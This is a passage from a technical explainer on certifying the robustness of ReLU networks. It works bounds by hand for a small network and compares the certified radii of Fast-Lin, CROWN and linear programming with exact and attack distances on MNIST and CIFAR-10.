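CROWN falls short of Fast-Lin by 0.375. The wider range of $z_3$ accounts for 0.125 of this, because it raises that neuron's upper line. The steeper lower lines in the last step account for the other 0.25.

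We can check Tang's ceiling on Fast-Lin's calculation. The coefficient of $a_3$ is $-1$ and its gap is 1.125, while $a_1$ and $a_2$ have coefficients 0.5 and 1.5 and gaps of 0.75 each. Multiplying each gap by the absolute value of its coefficient and adding the results gives a ceiling of $1.125 + 0.375 + 1.125 = 2.625$. The actual error is $1.9 - 0.025 = 1.875$, which is below the ceiling.

### What happens as the ball grows

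Let the ball around $(1, 0)$ have size $\epsilon$ instead of 1. Both first-layer neurons range from $1 - 2\epsilon$ to $1 + 2\epsilon$, so they are always on up to $\epsilon = 0.5$ and unstable beyond it. Repeating the calculation for $\epsilon$ between 0.5 and 1 gives these margin bounds:

$$\text{interval arithmetic: } 0.9 - 2\epsilon, \qquad \text{Fast-Lin: } 1.9 - 2.5\epsilon + \frac{0.625}{\epsilon}, \qquad \text{CROWN: } 4.15 - 4.5\epsilon.$$

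| Ball size | Unstable neurons (Fast-Lin and CROWN) | Interval arithmetic | Fast-Lin | CROWN | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.858 | 0.775 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3 | −1.1 | 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.9 |

Up to a radius of 0.5, the linear bounds are exact, even though $z_3$ is already unstable. Beyond that, the true minimum stays at 1.9, but the bounds keep falling. A larger ball lets the input move further and also widens the gaps in the first layer and, through the wider range of $z_3$, in the second. The margin bound reaches zero at a radius of about 0.49 for interval arithmetic, 0.92 for CROWN and 1.01 for Fast-Lin. The input has no adversarial example at any radius, so these certified radii are limited by the slack in the bounds, which grows with the ball until it equals the true margin.

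### The same network around another input

In the ball of size 1 around $(-0.5, 0)$, $x_1$ lies between $-1.5$ and 0.5, and $x_2$ again lies between $-1$ and 1. Both first-layer neurons range from $-2.5$ to 1.5. This ball also contains the point $(0, 1)$, so the true minimum is again 1.9.

With $a_1, a_2 \in [0, 1.5]$, interval arithmetic gives $z_3 \in [-1.5, 1.5]$ and $z_4 \in [0, 3]$. The lower bound on the margin is $0 - 1.5 + 1.9 = 0.4$, which certifies the ball.

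**Fast-Lin.** The slope is $1.5/4 = 0.375$ and the gap is 0.9375. The bounds on the second layer are

$$z_3 \ge 0.375(z_1 - z_2) - 0.9375 = 0.75 x_2 - 0.9375 \ge -1.6875,$$

$$z_4 \ge 0.375(z_1 + z_2) = 0.75 x_1 \ge -1.125.$$

By symmetry $z_3 \le 1.6875$, and $z_4 \le 0.75x_1 + 1.875 \le 2.25$. Fast-Lin thus treats $z_4$ as unstable, although a sum of two ReLU outputs can't be negative. The lower line for $z_4$ has slope $2.25/3.375 = 2/3$, and the upper line for $z_3$ has slope 0.5 and gap 0.84375. Hence

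$$g \ge \tfrac23 z_4 - 0.5 z_3 - 0.84375 + 1.9 = \tfrac16 a_1 + \tfrac76 a_2 + 1.05625$$

$$\ge 0.0625 z_1 + 0.4375 z_2 + 1.05625 = 0.5 x_1 - 0.375 x_2 + 1.05625.$$

At $x_1 = -1.5$, $x_2 = 1$, this equals $-1.125 + 1.05625 \approx -0.069$, so Fast-Lin fails to certify a ball that interval arithmetic certifies.

**CROWN.** This time $u = 1.5$ is smaller than $|l| = 2.5$, so the lower lines are flat. The bound on $z_3$ is

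$$z_3 \ge 0 - 0.375 z_2 - 0.9375 \ge -0.5625 - 0.9375 = -1.5,$$

with 1.5 as the upper limit, and $z_4$ lies in $[0, 2.25]$. CROWN therefore knows that $z_4$ is always on. The gap for $z_3$ is 0.75, and

$$g \ge z_4 - 0.5 z_3 - 0.75 + 1.9 = 0.5 a_1 + 1.5 a_2 + 1.15 \ge 1.15.$$

| Ball around (−0.5, 0) | Interval arithmetic | Fast-Lin | CROWN | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of $z_3$ | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.69 to 1.69 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
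| Range of $z_4$ | 0 to 3 | −1.125 to 2.25 | 0 to 2.25 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Minimum of the margin | 0.4 | −0.069 | 1.15 | 1.9 |

### Fast-Lip on both balls

Fast-Lip takes the on/off information from Fast-Lin and bounds the steepness of the margin. Around $(1, 0)$, the margin at the centre is $2 - 0 + 1.9 = 3.9$. The neuron $z_4$ is always on and the other three are unstable. Starting from the output, the slope of the margin with respect to $a_1$ is 1 through $z_4$, minus either 0 or 1 through $z_3$, so it lies in $[0, 1]$. With respect to $a_2$ it is 1 plus either 0 or 1, so it lies in $[1, 2]$. Since $z_1$ and $z_2$ may also be off, the slopes with respect to the inputs are

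$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_1} \in [0, 1] + [0, 2] = [0, 3], \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_2} \in [0, 1] - [0, 2] = [-2, 1].$$

For $\ell_\infty$ changes, $L$ is the sum of the largest absolute values, $3 + 2 = 5$, so the certified radius is $3.9/5 = 0.78$.

Working from the input side instead gives a smaller radius here. The slopes of $z_3$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1, 1]$ and $[0, 2]$, and those of $z_4$ in $[0, 2]$ and $[-1, 1]$. Combining them as if they were independent gives

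$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_1} \in [0, 2] + [-1, 1] = [-1, 3], \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_2} \in [-1, 1] - [0, 2] = [-3, 1],$$

so $L = 6$ and the radius is $3.9/6 = 0.65$. This order loses track of the fact that $z_3$ and $z_4$ receive the same two ReLU outputs.

Around $(-0.5, 0)$ the margin at the centre is only 1.9, and Fast-Lin's range for $z_4$ includes negative values, so $z_4$ counts as a fourth unstable neuron. Both orders of calculation now give $L = 6$ and a radius of $1.9/6 \approx 0.317$. If Fast-Lip used the fact that $z_4$ is never negative, calculating from the output side would again give $L = 5$, and the radius would be 0.38. Narrower ranges can never make Fast-Lip's bound worse, because they only rule out on/off patterns.

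### Choosing slopes for each bound separately

CROWN's area rule gives a weaker bound than Fast-Lin in one ball and a stronger one in the other, and around $(1, 0)$ a different choice of slopes improves on both. The range for $z_3$ is narrowest, at $[-2.25, 2.25]$, when the lower lines for the first-layer neurons have slope 0.75, as in Fast-Lin. The last step bounds $0.5a_1 + 1.5a_2 + 0.775$ from below, and flat lower lines are best there because ReLU outputs are never negative. With these choices, the margin bound rises to 0.775.

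This combination uses one slope for a first-layer neuron when bounding $z_3$ and another when bounding the margin. That is sound because each calculation needs only a valid line. No choice of lower slopes gives a better bound in this ball. In the last step, the linear function obtained from the lower lines, without its constant, takes opposite values at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so the minimum of the full function can't exceed the constant.

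*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) uses this freedom. For each neuron it bounds, it searches for new slopes in the earlier layers by gradient steps. On MNIST networks with 20 ReLUs per layer, it increased CROWN's average $\ell_\infty$ radius by 6.5% with five layers and by 31% with twenty. The larger gain in the deeper network is consistent with slack building up from layer to layer. The search is not guaranteed to find the best slopes, because the problem is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers.

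### Keeping the better of two ranges

Interval arithmetic shows that $z_4$ is never negative, so combining the interval ranges with Fast-Lin's corrects the mistake about this neuron. Tang's general algorithm, IBP-Lin, keeps the tighter limits for every neuron, including the output, so its result is never worse than that of interval arithmetic alone. Around $(-0.5, 0)$, with Fast-Lin's lines, it would return the interval bound of 0.4 instead of $-0.069$.

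Luna, the verifier component by LeCates and Wu, runs interval arithmetic first and uses back-substitution only to tighten the ranges of neurons that are still unstable. For $z_4$ it would keep the range $[0, 3]$, which is wider than CROWN's $[0, 2.25]$. The extra width doesn't affect the back-substitution that follows, because $z_4$ is always on and its ReLU passes the value through unchanged.

Stopping the substitution early can also tighten the bound. Around $(-0.5, 0)$, Fast-Lin reaches $\tfrac16 a_1 + \tfrac76 a_2 + 1.05625$ before its final step. Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ are never negative, the margin is at least 1.056, whereas continuing to the input gives a lower bound of $-0.069$. Tang proves that the loss from substituting too far can be arbitrarily large in some networks, contrary to the common assumption that more back-substitution means tighter bounds.

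### When narrower ranges make the bound worse

With the triangle relaxation, tighter inner bounds never make the margin bound worse. Narrowing a neuron's input range gives a triangle that lies inside the original one, so a linear program over the triangles has a smaller feasible set and its minimum can only rise or stay the same.

The guarantee fails with a fixed rule for choosing lines, because a change in the range can change the slope of the lower line, and the region between the new lines may include points that the old region excluded. Fast-Lin's calculation around $(-0.5, 0)$ is an example. The table shows the result of the full back-substitution when some of the second-layer limits come from interval arithmetic.

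| Second-layer ranges | Fast-Lin's margin bound |
|---|---|
| Fast-Lin's own | −0.069 |
| $z_3$ narrowed to [−1.5, 1.5] | 0.025 |
| $z_4$ narrowed to [0, 2.25] | −0.444 |
| Both narrowed | −0.35 |

Narrowing $z_3$ improves the bound because the bound uses the upper line for $z_3$, whose gap falls from 0.844 to 0.75. Narrowing $z_4$ weakens the bound, even though it replaces an approximate line with the exact value. The slope for $z_4$ rises from $2/3$ to 1, so the coefficients of $a_1$ and $a_2$ rise from $1/6$ and $7/6$ to $1/2$ and $3/2$. Fast-Lin then bounds $a_1$ and $a_2$ with lines that go below zero, and the larger coefficients increase the resulting loss from 1.125 to 1.5. A verifier that adopts the interval limits for hidden neurons should therefore compare the final margin bounds too.

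CROWN's rule can fail more abruptly because its slope jumps between 0 and 1. Suppose the margin is $\max(0, z) - z$, which is never negative, and the computed range of $z$ is $[-1, 1.1]$. CROWN uses slope 1, so the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0. If a better calculation narrows the range to $[-1, 0.9]$, CROWN switches to slope 0, which leaves $-z$, and the bound drops to $-0.9$.

### Theorems on tightness

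Lyu and colleagues work out when tighter lines guarantee tighter bounds. They call a lower line tighter than another if it lies above it at every point strictly between $l$ and $u$. By this definition, none of the lower lines of an unstable ReLU with slopes from 0 to 1 is tighter than another. They observe cases in which tighter lines give looser bounds, and prove that this can't happen if every calculation in the network uses the same pair of lines for a given neuron, a condition they call self-consistency. Under this condition, CROWN gives the same bound as a linear program with the same lines, and tighter lines shrink the set over which that program minimises.

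The failure with $z_4$ doesn't contradict this theorem, because the theorem requires the ranges to come from the lines themselves, whereas the range showing that $z_4$ is never negative came from interval arithmetic. Back-substitution used that range to choose a line but couldn't enforce it as a constraint. Lyu and colleagues also show, without requiring the ranges to come from the lines, that lowering an upper line or raising a lower line never loosens the final bound if the slopes stay fixed. This covers the gain from narrowing $z_3$, where the slope stayed at 0.5 and only the height of the upper line changed.

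The rule of smallest area also has some theoretical support. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) proves that lines that are tightest by this kind of measure stay tightest through one layer of propagation. The result does not extend to whole networks, and *DualApp* (2022) gives this as the reason that methods based on single-neuron measures do best only on certain networks.

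For sigmoid networks, *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* compares VeriNet and DeepCert, two verifiers with different rules for choosing the lines that bound each activation. VeriNet certified the larger average radius on 13 of 20 networks and DeepCert on the other 7, usually by a small margin. The paper also tracks the hidden-layer ranges in two networks, one where VeriNet did better and one where DeepCert did. In both, the more successful verifier mostly had narrower ranges, and its advantage tended to grow towards the output. This is consistent with inner bounds determining the final radius, though two networks are a small sample.

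The same study proves that rules for single neurons can be optimal for the whole network if the later weights are non-negative and, in the first layer, all the weights attached to a given input have the same sign. The study's rule chooses lines that do not overestimate the range of any activation's output. This is an easy case, however, because every neuron reaches its lowest value at the same corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball, so interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of each score.

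Tang uses non-negative weights to study the effect of depth. If all biases are zero, every neuron after the first hidden layer is always on, so Fast-Lin adds no new error there and the later layers only rescale the error from the first. With 100 neurons per layer and every weight equal to 0.005, each layer halves the error, while weights of 0.02 double it. Ten such layers shrink or grow the error by a factor of about 1,000. Tang describes this as a phase transition between errors that vanish and errors that explode with depth. But here the network's true outputs shrink or grow by the same factor, so the error relative to the outputs doesn't change. The result shows how weights carry an early error forward, but not that smaller weights lead to larger certified radii.

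The looseness of a bound depends on both the function and how a network computes it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions can be computed by a ReLU network whose bounds are exact. For convex piecewise-linear functions of one input, such networks exist under DeepPoly, which is equivalent to CROWN, and under the triangle relaxation, but not in general under interval arithmetic. The triangle relaxation allows exponentially more of these networks than DeepPoly does, so there are more that training could find.

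## How close to the true distances did the 2018 methods come?

On small networks with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified radii that were 29% to 46% of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. On networks with a thousand or more neurons per layer, nobody could compute the true distance, and attacks succeeded at 4 to 21 times the certified radius. The radii and times for Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN in this section date from 2018, and later verifiers do better.

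### The experiments

Weng and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They chose the training settings for accuracy, not robustness. (They also tested networks trained on adversarial examples, which had much larger certified radii.) The networks have two to seven layers, counting the output layer. The results are averages over 100 test images, leaving out those the network misclassified, and all times are for a single processor core.

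For each image they computed the radius against three rival classes: the runner-up, a randomly chosen class, and the class the network scored lowest. The figures below are for the random class and $\ell_\infty$ changes unless stated otherwise. A radius against one random rival is at least as large as the radius that protects the answer against all nine, so these averages are a better guide to how tight the methods are than to how safe the networks are. Zhang and colleagues later ran CROWN on the same networks, images and random rivals, so the two sets of results are directly comparable.

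For comparison, Weng and colleagues computed radii from the norm product and linear programming, as well as CLEVER scores. For upper bounds, they ran 3,000 steps per image of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for the closest adversarial example. This attack usually found closer examples than projected gradient descent (PGD), the other standard attack. For $\ell_1$ changes, they used a related attack, EAD. On the smallest networks, they also computed the exact distance with Reluplex.

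### Small networks, where the exact distance is available

Reluplex could handle only MNIST networks with fewer than 100 neurons. The table shows the average $\ell_\infty$ distances for the two networks with 20 neurons per layer. Here the linear programming solver computed the hidden-layer ranges as well as the output bound.

| Layers | Rival class | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Linear programming | Exact | Attack | Exact ÷ Fast-Lin |
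|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runner-up | 0.0167 | 0.0191 | 0.0197 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 | 2.2 |
| 2 | Random | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Least likely | 0.0398 | 0.0448 | 0.0462 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Runner-up | 0.0094 | 0.0158 | 0.0171 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Random | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Least likely | 0.0196 | 0.0304 | 0.0326 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 | 3.4 |

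According to the abstract of the Fast-Lin paper, the gap to the exact distance in small networks is "2-3X". That describes these results fairly well, although the last row exceeds it. The gap is wider with three layers than with two for every rival class.

Fast-Lin was much faster than Reluplex. With two layers, Reluplex took 38 seconds per image on average and Fast-Lin took 3 milliseconds. With three layers, the averages were 11.6 hours and 6 milliseconds, a factor of nearly 7 million. At 11.6 hours per image, Reluplex would take about 48 days to process 100 images on one processor core.

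Very little of the loss in $\ell_\infty$ comes from Fast-Lin's shortcuts. The solver found the best bound that the triangle relaxation allows, but this raised the radius on the three-layer network by only 7%, leaving it 2.8 times too small. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports a similar shortfall on other MNIST networks. The solver helped much more in $\ell_2$, where it raised the average radius on the two-layer network from 0.63 to 0.92, about halfway to the attack's distance of 1.20.

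Reluplex gave exact distances only in $\ell_\infty$. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed them for the same two networks in all three norms. Its method gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and passes the problem to a commercial solver. In $\ell_\infty$ it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The best certified $\ell_\infty$ radius was less than half the exact distance, and the gap was substantial in every norm. Part of the gap may arise because Tjeng and colleagues counted only valid images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, whereas the certificates cover the whole ball, including points with negative pixel values.

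### Larger networks

For networks with 1,024 or 2,048 neurons per layer, the attack gives the only upper bound. In the table, "4 × 1,024" means four layers with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer. The linear programming solver used Fast-Lin's ranges for the hidden layers.

| Average $\ell_\infty$ distance | MNIST 2 × 1,024 | MNIST 3 × 1,024 | MNIST 4 × 1,024 | CIFAR 5 × 2,048 | CIFAR 6 × 2,048 | CIFAR 7 × 1,024 |
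|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 0.00263 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 | <0.00001 | <0.00001 | <0.00001 |
| Fast-Lip | 0.02512 | 0.01236 | 0.00264 | 0.00030 | 0.00007 | 0.00008 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.03083 | 0.02216 | 0.00823 | 0.00170 | 0.00090 | 0.00134 |
| Linear programming | 0.03386 | 0.02428 | – | – | – | – |
| CROWN | 0.03353 | 0.02576 | 0.00997 | 0.00212 | 0.00114 | 0.00169 |
| CROWN on tanh networks | – | – | – | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
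| CLEVER (estimate) | 0.0708 | 0.0717 | 0.0793 | 0.0147 | 0.0131 | 0.0112 |
| Attack | 0.1291 | 0.1484 | 0.1303 | 0.0235 | 0.0187 | 0.0218 |
| Attack ÷ Fast-Lin | 4.2 | 6.7 | 15.8 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 16.3 |
| Attack ÷ CROWN | 3.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |

On the MNIST networks, Fast-Lin's certified radius fell by almost three quarters between two layers and four, but the attack needed changes of about the same size at every depth. Ranking these networks by certified radius would therefore make the four-layer one look far more fragile, which the attack results don't support. The radius depends on more than depth, since the seven-layer CIFAR network has a larger certified radius than the six-layer one, which has twice as many neurons per layer.

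CROWN improved on Fast-Lin by 21% on the four-layer MNIST network and 26% on the seven-layer CIFAR network, which is small compared with gaps of about 16 times. On the three-layer MNIST network, however, CROWN did better than linear programming, which was possible because linear programming used Fast-Lin's hidden-layer ranges while CROWN computed its own. A two-layer network has only one hidden layer, whose ranges are exact for both methods, and there linear programming did slightly better.

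The CIFAR radii are tiny in practical terms. If pixel values span a range of 1, as is usual, an 8-bit image stores them in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. Fast-Lin and CROWN both certify an average radius below that for all three CIFAR networks. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of this size around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image, so the certificate covers only changes too small for the format to store. The attack on the seven-layer network needed a change of five or six steps.

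The gaps in the other norms follow the same pattern. With two layers of 1,024 neurons, the attack's average $\ell_2$ distance was just under 3 times Fast-Lin's radius, so in this norm the advertised factor does hold for a larger network. With four layers the ratio was 10, and on the seven-layer CIFAR network it was 16 in $\ell_2$ and 26 in $\ell_1$.

Zhang and colleagues report no attack distances for the tanh networks, so the size of the gap is unknown. The table omits the MNIST results because the paper lists the same averages under three layers in its main comparison and under four layers in its appendix.

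### Nearer and more distant rivals

An image should need a larger change to be classified as the least likely class than as the runner-up, and a tight certified radius should be larger too. As another way to see what limits the radius, the table shows how much each distance grows from the runner-up to the least likely class.

| Network | Growth in certified radius (Fast-Lin) | Growth in exact or attack distance |
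|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 2.3 times | 2.8 times (exact) |
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times (exact) |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 1.3 times | 1.9 times (attack) |
| CIFAR, 7 × 1,024 | 1.2 times | 3.3 times (attack) |

On the small networks, the certified radius follows the true distance fairly well. On the seven-layer CIFAR network, it hardly depends on the rival class. This would happen if the bounds loosen so quickly as the ball grows that they use up a large margin at almost the same radius as a small one. In that case, the certified radius mostly reflects the size of ball at which the bounds become too loose to be useful, and says little about how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

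### What the distance to an attack can show

The ratio of the attack's distance to the certified radius combines two errors, because the radius falls short of the true distance and the attack's distance may exceed it. Both errors are known for the three-layer network with 20 neurons per layer. The true distance is 3.0 times Fast-Lin's radius and the attack's distance is 1.2 times the true distance, which gives a combined ratio of 3.5. For the four-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, only the combined ratio of 15.8 is known, so the true average distance may lie anywhere between 0.008 and 0.130.

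The higher values in that range are more plausible. Fast-Lin is within a factor of 3 of the truth only if the true average is 0.025 or less, which would mean that the attack overshot at least fivefold. On the small networks it overshot by only 4% to 19%. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), which also used small networks, found that the Carlini–Wagner attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of the minimum. The CLEVER scores also support the higher values, but they are weaker evidence because they can exceed the true distance, and often do according to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They averaged a little over half the exact distance on the small networks, and on the four-layer network the average score is almost ten times Fast-Lin's radius.

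Attacks can also miss adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their exact method on MNIST networks trained to be certifiable. At radius 0.1, PGD found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the test images, although 4.38% had one. On a network trained for radius 0.4, it found them for 39% at that radius, although 49% had one. PGD missed most often when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the allowed ball. Most of the factor of 15.8 therefore probably comes from the certificate, but the 2018 measurements can't prove it.

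Attacks also show where certification is impossible, so *SDP-CROWN* (2025) treats tight bounds as necessary only where the lowest margin found by PGD is still positive.

Exact solvers now allow a more direct check of CROWN's margin bound at a fixed radius. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) compared the bound with the true minimum margin for ten MNIST images. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01, the average error was 0.47 and the average relative error was 7%. At a radius of 0.1, these rose to 42.7 and 575%. The bound can therefore be nearly exact in a small ball but useless in a larger one, and the search for a certified radius stops somewhere in between. PGD was also inexact on CIFAR-10, where the margins it found were on average 0.17 to 0.20 above the true minimum.

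### No fast method can promise a fixed factor

One might hope for an algorithm that always comes within, say, a factor of 3 of the true distance. Weng and colleagues proved that for $\ell_1$ changes no such algorithm can be fast on every ReLU network, unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. More precisely, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of

$$(1 - o(1)) \ln n,$$

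where $n$ is the number of neurons and $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. The unavoidable factor therefore increases with the size of the network.

The proof starts from the set cover problem, where the goal is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain all $n$ elements. In the simplest version, each input of the network is 1 if a particular set is chosen and 0 if it isn't. Each element has a neuron that computes "or" over the inputs for the sets containing it, and the output is positive only if every element is covered. The smallest $\ell_1$ change to an all-zero input that makes the output positive is therefore the number of sets in the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that this number is hard to approximate within a factor of about $\ln n$, so the distance is too. The full proof extends the construction to inputs that can take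 any real value.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and its proof uses networks built to encode a hard puzzle. It doesn't explain why the gap on a trained digit classifier is 16 rather than 3, or settle whether another method could come much closer to the true distances on the networks people use.

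## Is there a limit to what one pair of lines per neuron can prove?

There is a limit for ReLU networks. If a method bounds each neuron's output using only the range of that neuron's own pre-activation value, its margin bound cannot exceed the optimum of a linear program over triangle relaxations. On trained networks, this optimum is often well below the true margin. The limit applies to Fast-Lin, CROWN and several methods that other groups derived in quite different ways. Relaxations that consider several inputs or several neurons jointly can exceed this limit, but they require more computation.

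### Different derivations, same bounds

Given the pre-activation bounds, the only free choice in back-substitution through ReLUs is the lower slope of each unstable neuron. Two methods that choose the same slopes therefore compute the same bounds, even if their derivations differ. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* groups the methods of its time by this choice.

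| Lower slope of an unstable ReLU | Methods |
|---|---|
| $u/(u-l)$, parallel to the upper line | Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, Wong and Kolter's algorithm |
| 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area | CROWN, DeepPoly |
| The best choice for the margin in question | Linear program over triangle relaxations |

The last row follows from the way Wong and Kolter derived their bounds. They started from a linear program whose variables are the values of all the neurons. Each unstable ReLU with input $z$ and output $a$ contributes the three sides of its triangle:

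$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l).$$

Every linear program has a dual, a second program in which each feasible solution gives a lower bound on the minimum of the original. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of this linear program is a backward pass through the network, with one free number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. The pass multiplies the coefficient of the neuron's output by $u/(u-l)$ if the coefficient is negative and by $\alpha$ if it is positive, so $\alpha$ is the slope of the neuron's lower line. Setting $\alpha$ to $u/(u-l)$ for every unstable neuron gives Fast-Lin's bounds, and choosing it by CROWN's area rule gives CROWN's bounds. The best choice of $\alpha$ for each neuron gives the optimum of the original linear program, because a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value.

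These equalities assume identical pre-activation bounds and exact arithmetic. DeepZ and DeepPoly, which come from program analysis, also account for rounding errors. Neurify adds a search that splits neurons into cases. CROWN and DeepPoly agree on ReLU networks except possibly where $u = |l|$, because slopes 0 and 1 then leave the same area and an implementation may pick either.

### Why no choice of lines can beat the triangle

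If a method bounds each ReLU below by a convex function and above by a concave one (a straight line is both), the region between the two functions is convex and contains the ReLU's graph from $l$ to $u$. It therefore also contains the triangle, which is the smallest convex region containing that graph. A linear program over the triangles searches a subset of the points that the method allows, so its minimum is at least as high as the minimum over all those points.

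The same reasoning covers the hidden layers. The first layer's ranges are exact in any case. If the program computes the second layer's ranges, they are at least as narrow as any other method's, so that layer's triangles are no larger, and so on up to the output. Keeping the better of CROWN's and interval arithmetic's ranges is still subject to the limit, because interval arithmetic is also a looser relaxation of the same kind. CROWN's convex quadratic bounds are subject to it too, since the triangle's lower boundary is the ReLU itself and no parabola below the ReLU can improve on it.

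The small network worked by hand earlier shows this limit. In the ball of size 1 around $(1, 0)$, the true minimum margin is 1.9, but the linear program and the best choice of slopes both give a bound of 0.775. The linear program reaches its minimum at the input $(0, 0)$, where $a_1 = a_2 = 0$ and so $z_3 = 0$. The neuron's true output there is 0, but the triangle over its range $[-2.25, 2.25]$ includes values up to 1.125, which lowers the margin bound by 1.125. The bound keeps falling as the ball grows and reaches zero at a radius of about 1.72, compared with 1.01 for Fast-Lin and 0.92 for CROWN. No method in the family can certify a larger radius than 1.72 here, although the input has no adversarial example at any distance.

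One might hope to do better by applying duality to the original problem, with true ReLUs instead of triangles. The method attaches a price to each equation that links one layer to the next, and lets the minimisation violate the equation if it pays the price. Any set of prices gives a valid lower bound. Once the equations have prices, the neurons no longer interact, and each contributes a separate problem of the form

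$$\min_{l \le z \le u} \; \mu z - \lambda \max(0, z).$$

This is the minimum of a linear function over the graph of the ReLU. Over a triangle, a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ all lie on the graph. The triangle and the true ReLU therefore give the same minimum for every choice of Lagrange multipliers, so the best bound is also the same. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* proves the corresponding result for sigmoid, tanh and other common activations. The dual is still useful in practice because its optimisation can be stopped at any point and still give a sound bound, whereas an unfinished minimisation may give a value that is too high.

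### How far the limit falls short of the truth

To measure the effect, the same paper solved the linear program for every neuron of a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. This took about 100 million programs and more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines, so the comparison of certified radii uses only ten images per dataset. The table gives average $\ell_\infty$ distances for some of the networks. "Output only" means the program used Wong and Kolter's fast bounds for the hidden layers.

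| Network and training | Wong and Kolter's fast method | Linear program, output only | Linear program, every neuron | PGD attack | Attack ÷ best radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 100, ordinary | 0.0142 | 0.0151 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 500, ordinary | 0.0126 | 0.0133 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 500, adversarial examples | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.5 |
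| MNIST, 6-layer convolutional, ordinary | 0.0061 | 0.0064 | 0.0088 | 0.0433 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional, trained to be certifiable | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer convolutional, ordinary | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 2.4 |

For the median MNIST image, the attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times the best relaxed radius in networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times in networks trained to be certifiable. On CIFAR-10, it was mostly 1.5 to 2 times the best relaxed radius. Untrained networks with random weights had gaps of similar size, so training alone doesn't create the gaps.

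In the deeper networks, most of the gain comes from the hidden layers. On the six-layer convolutional network, solving the program for the output alone raised the radius by 5%, and solving it for every neuron raised it by 43%. The search stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the fast method's radius, so the program's radii may be slightly too small, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

Part of the ratio could still come from the attack missing closer adversarial examples. To address this, a second experiment runs an exact solver, limited to one hour per image, on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The experiment measures the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as given or after some allowed change. The attack gives a lower bound on this share, and each certificate gives an upper bound.

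| Training | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Attack, at least | Exact solver | Linear program, at most | Fast method, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Trained to be certifiable | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

On the network trained with adversarial examples, the exact solver proved at least 65.6% of the test images safe, while the linear program certified only 38.4%. At least 27% of the images are therefore safe but uncertified because of the relaxation. When the network was trained to be certifiable, the linear program came within three percentage points of the exact answer.

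### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

The triangle depends only on the range of $z$, not on which input values produce a given $z$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) instead relaxes the whole neuron, $a = \max(0, w \cdot x + b)$, as a function of all its inputs, each with its own range. The relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of this function.

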